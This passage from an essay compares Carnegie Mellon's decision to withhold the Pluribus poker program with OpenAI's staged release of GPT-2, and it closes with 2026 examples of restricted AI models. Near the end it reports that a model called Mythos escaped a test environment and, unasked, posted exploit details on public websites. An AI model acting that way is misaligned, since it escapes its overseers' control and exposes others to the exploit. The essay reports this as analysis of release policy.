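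At first OpenAI set no timetable for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists the steps as 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

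### Who has cited Pluribus

In July 2019 *Let's Read*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members take a strong interest in AI risk, went through the Pluribus paper. The passage on the code is headed "Too dangerous to be released, again". The post does not mention GPT-2, but "again" almost certainly refers to it, because GPT-2 had set off a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI* noted.

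The LessWrong writer's heading is stronger than the decision it describes. Brown and Sandholm wrote that the risk of release outweighed the benefits, which can be true of a small risk if the benefits are smaller still. OpenAI's announcement does not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release either. The text under the heading is more careful. It calls the risk "unspecified" and adds that news articles had described it as a risk of wrecking online gambling. The *Science* paper does not specify the risk, though Brown had named the poker community in interviews. The writer also estimated that the hardware needed to run Pluribus cost under $2,000 and thought it would soon pay for itself in online poker.

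Few people have since cited the case as an example of withholding AI. The clearest academic example is Hagendorff's paper on "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge that people consider too dangerous to produce or share. Hagendorff lists Pluribus among applications that researchers held back "in less obvious places as a result of risk assessments", and predicts that people will use AI to win money illegitimately in any online game that pays. The account goes beyond the evidence in mentioning a risk assessment, because Brown and Sandholm published only a conclusion about the risk. It also goes too far in saying that they wanted to protect online poker companies and the poker community, because the sentence quoted in support mentions neither.

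Other researchers cite Pluribus for different reasons. *DecisionHoldem* (2022), which describes a poker program with public code, says that the code and "main technical details" of the poker programs published in *Science* are not available. This objection is about access to the science, and it is too harsh for Pluribus, whose supplement contains a good deal of detail. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, cites Pluribus as an example of a program that learned to bluff.

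The decision has therefore had little visible influence. In August 2019, OpenAI published a timeline of how other groups were handling the release of language models and related research, but it did not include Pluribus. Poker researchers have not settled on a common practice. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse advanced poker agents in real-money games, but responds by releasing the code and data solely for research purposes, a condition that cheats can ignore. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which presents a method for exploiting opponents' mistakes, states in response to a standard checklist question about safeguards that the paper poses no high risk of misuse. That answer is not obviously right, because a bot at low-stakes tables would need to exploit mistakes, though much depends on how well such a program plays full poker.

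### Pluribus and GPT-2 compared

| | GPT-2 | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld at first | Full model's weights, training code, dataset | The program and its finished blueprint strategy |
| Published at first | Paper, much smaller model, code to run it | Paper, pseudocode, records of hands |
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Cheating at online poker |
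| Who would bear the harm | Potentially anyone who reads text online | Other players, and the sites if players left |
| Explanation | A long announcement and two follow-up reports | One sentence in the paper, and remarks in interviews |
| Later release | Full model after nine months | None |

The harm from Pluribus was much easier to picture than the harm from GPT-2, and a poker site could in principle add up the players' losses. GPT-2's harm depended on whether its false text would change what people believed, which OpenAI's partners had to investigate. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI said that the small increase from the 774-million version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model.

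OpenAI explained its decision at greater length, but critics still found its case weak. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Brown and Sandholm had better evidence of what their program could do, since it had beaten professionals, but they wrote far less about how people might misuse it.

Willison quotes Jack Clark, who helped to announce GPT-2, later reflecting on how hard it is to foresee when imagined harms will happen, on what scale and how severely. The harms from releasing Pluribus were easier to foresee, because people were already running poker bots for money.

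The two teams also had different things to protect. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) do not discuss Pluribus in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, but their account of who gains from publication fits it well. They argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use research but could not have produced it themselves. Source code matters most to the less skilled, because experts can rebuild it from a paper, and weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training. Pluribus's blueprint took little computing, so the code was the main barrier to reproducing it. GPT-2 needed far more computing, which made its weights worth withholding. Even so, by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

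A staged release would have suited Pluribus badly. Smaller versions of GPT-2 wrote less coherent text, so OpenAI could start with one that was less useful for misuse. A weaker version of Pluribus might still have beaten amateurs, and the first stage would then have carried much of the risk. But staged release let OpenAI monitor what happened after each stage and compare it with its fears, which Brown and Sandholm could not do after withholding their code. Hagendorff doubted how much this monitoring could find, since it focused on online communities and would miss private plans.

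### Whether it was an early instance

Pluribus was an early case of researchers withholding AI over concerns about misuse, but not the first. OpenAI's GPT-2 came before it, and two other teams followed OpenAI's example in May 2019. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model that it had used in a conversational program. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the large versions of Grover, a fake news generator they had built to study the threat.

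Older candidates are harder to judge. Hagendorff notes that the group behind Face2Face, a 2016 system for manipulating faces in video, did not release its code, but does not say why. Missing code alone proves little, because few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and their reasons are often practical and commercial (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*).

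Brown and Sandholm's earlier program, Libratus, raises the same difficulty. *DecisionHoldem* complains that its code is missing too. If Libratus's code was never public, keeping a poker program private was already normal for this team, and the stated concern about risk may have been the only new part. The licences held by Sandholm's companies could explain the older practice as well as a fear of cheating could.

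### The cost to replication

Whittlestone and Ovadya note that openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and that restricting it can leave control of AI with a few wealthy groups. Withholding Pluribus made its win rates harder to check and deprived poker researchers of a common opponent. *DecisionHoldem* tested its program against Slumbot and a reproduction of DeepStack, an earlier two-player program, because these were the strongest available to the public. Someone who builds a six-player program today cannot find out whether it would beat Pluribus.

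Defenders of the decision can reply that the paper and pseudocode preserved much of the scientific value. Hagendorff proposes an eight-grade scale from a bare idea to a ready-made product, on which pseudocode is third, a detailed paper fourth and source code seventh. The Pluribus release reached the fourth grade, and other researchers could use it. *DecisionHoldem* applies a similar idea to the one in Pluribus to two-player poker, combining depth-limited search with a varied set of simulated opponents. *Rational AI* (2021) used the published hands to investigate whether Pluribus and the professionals changed their style of play after gains and losses, with 9,933 decisions by the program and 49,665 by the humans.

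The reply is more convincing about the ideas than about the results, which other scientists had to take largely on trust. The gaps in the pseudocode hindered honest researchers as much as cheats. One reader of the LessWrong post asked whether it lacked anything crucial and how much work it would take to rebuild Pluribus.

Brown and Sandholm had options besides publishing the code or keeping it private. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between what to release, when to release it, and to whom. OpenAI varied all three with GPT-2. By August 2019 it had arranged for four research organisations to study the full model before the public could have it, and had drafted a non-commercial agreement for sharing models. If the exclusive licences permitted it, a similar agreement with one or two university laboratories would have let researchers check Pluribus independently at little risk to poker players.

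An independent check would also have helped with what Crootof (2019) calls the pretext problem in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, which is that developers may overstate a risk to justify secrecy that serves their own interests. Crootof, a law professor writing about AI research in general, recommends that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the concern is credible. Brown and Sandholm described Pluribus's capabilities thoroughly and disclosed their commercial interests, but they wrote only one sentence about risk, which gave outsiders very little to judge.

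Brown and his new colleagues explained more a year later. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), the paper on ReBeL, discusses cheating under the heading "Broader Impact". They perhaps explained more because NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun to require broader impact statements that year. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) describes the new requirement as a pilot in responsible publication.

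### Restricted models in 2026

Developers have since restricted far more capable systems. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public after it found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. The Decoder compared the decision with the handling of GPT-2 and judged that this time there was real evidence of danger. According to RubicOnline, Anthropic gave more than 40 technology companies access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing and also briefed the US government.

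Pluribus resembles Mythos more than GPT-2 in one way, because its developers had already measured the ability that worried them. The main difference from Mythos is that Anthropic gave its model to companies that could use it for defence. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes it completely, as Shevlane and Dafoe observe, so a head start helps defenders a lot. A poker site cannot change the game so that strong play stops winning, and Brown and Sandholm announced no arrangement to share the program with sites to help them detect bots.

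Anthropic also kept control of the model while others used it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access, but nobody can recall published code. GTO Wizard's records of what its customers look up show that central access can work for poker software too. The drawback, which Hagendorff lists for any such scheme, is that it concentrates power in a few organisations.

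RubicOnline also reports that Mythos escaped from a test environment when researchers asked it to try, then, without being asked, posted details of the exploit on public websites. Behaviour like this could be a reason to hold back a model even if nobody would misuse it. Pluribus could not have done anything similar, because it could only choose what to do in a hand of poker.

Governments now take part in some decisions about whether to release AI models. OpenAI planned to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of enterprise customers after a request from the Trump administration, according to press reports discussed in the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. No government is known to have taken part in Brown and Sandholm's decision about whether to release Pluribus.
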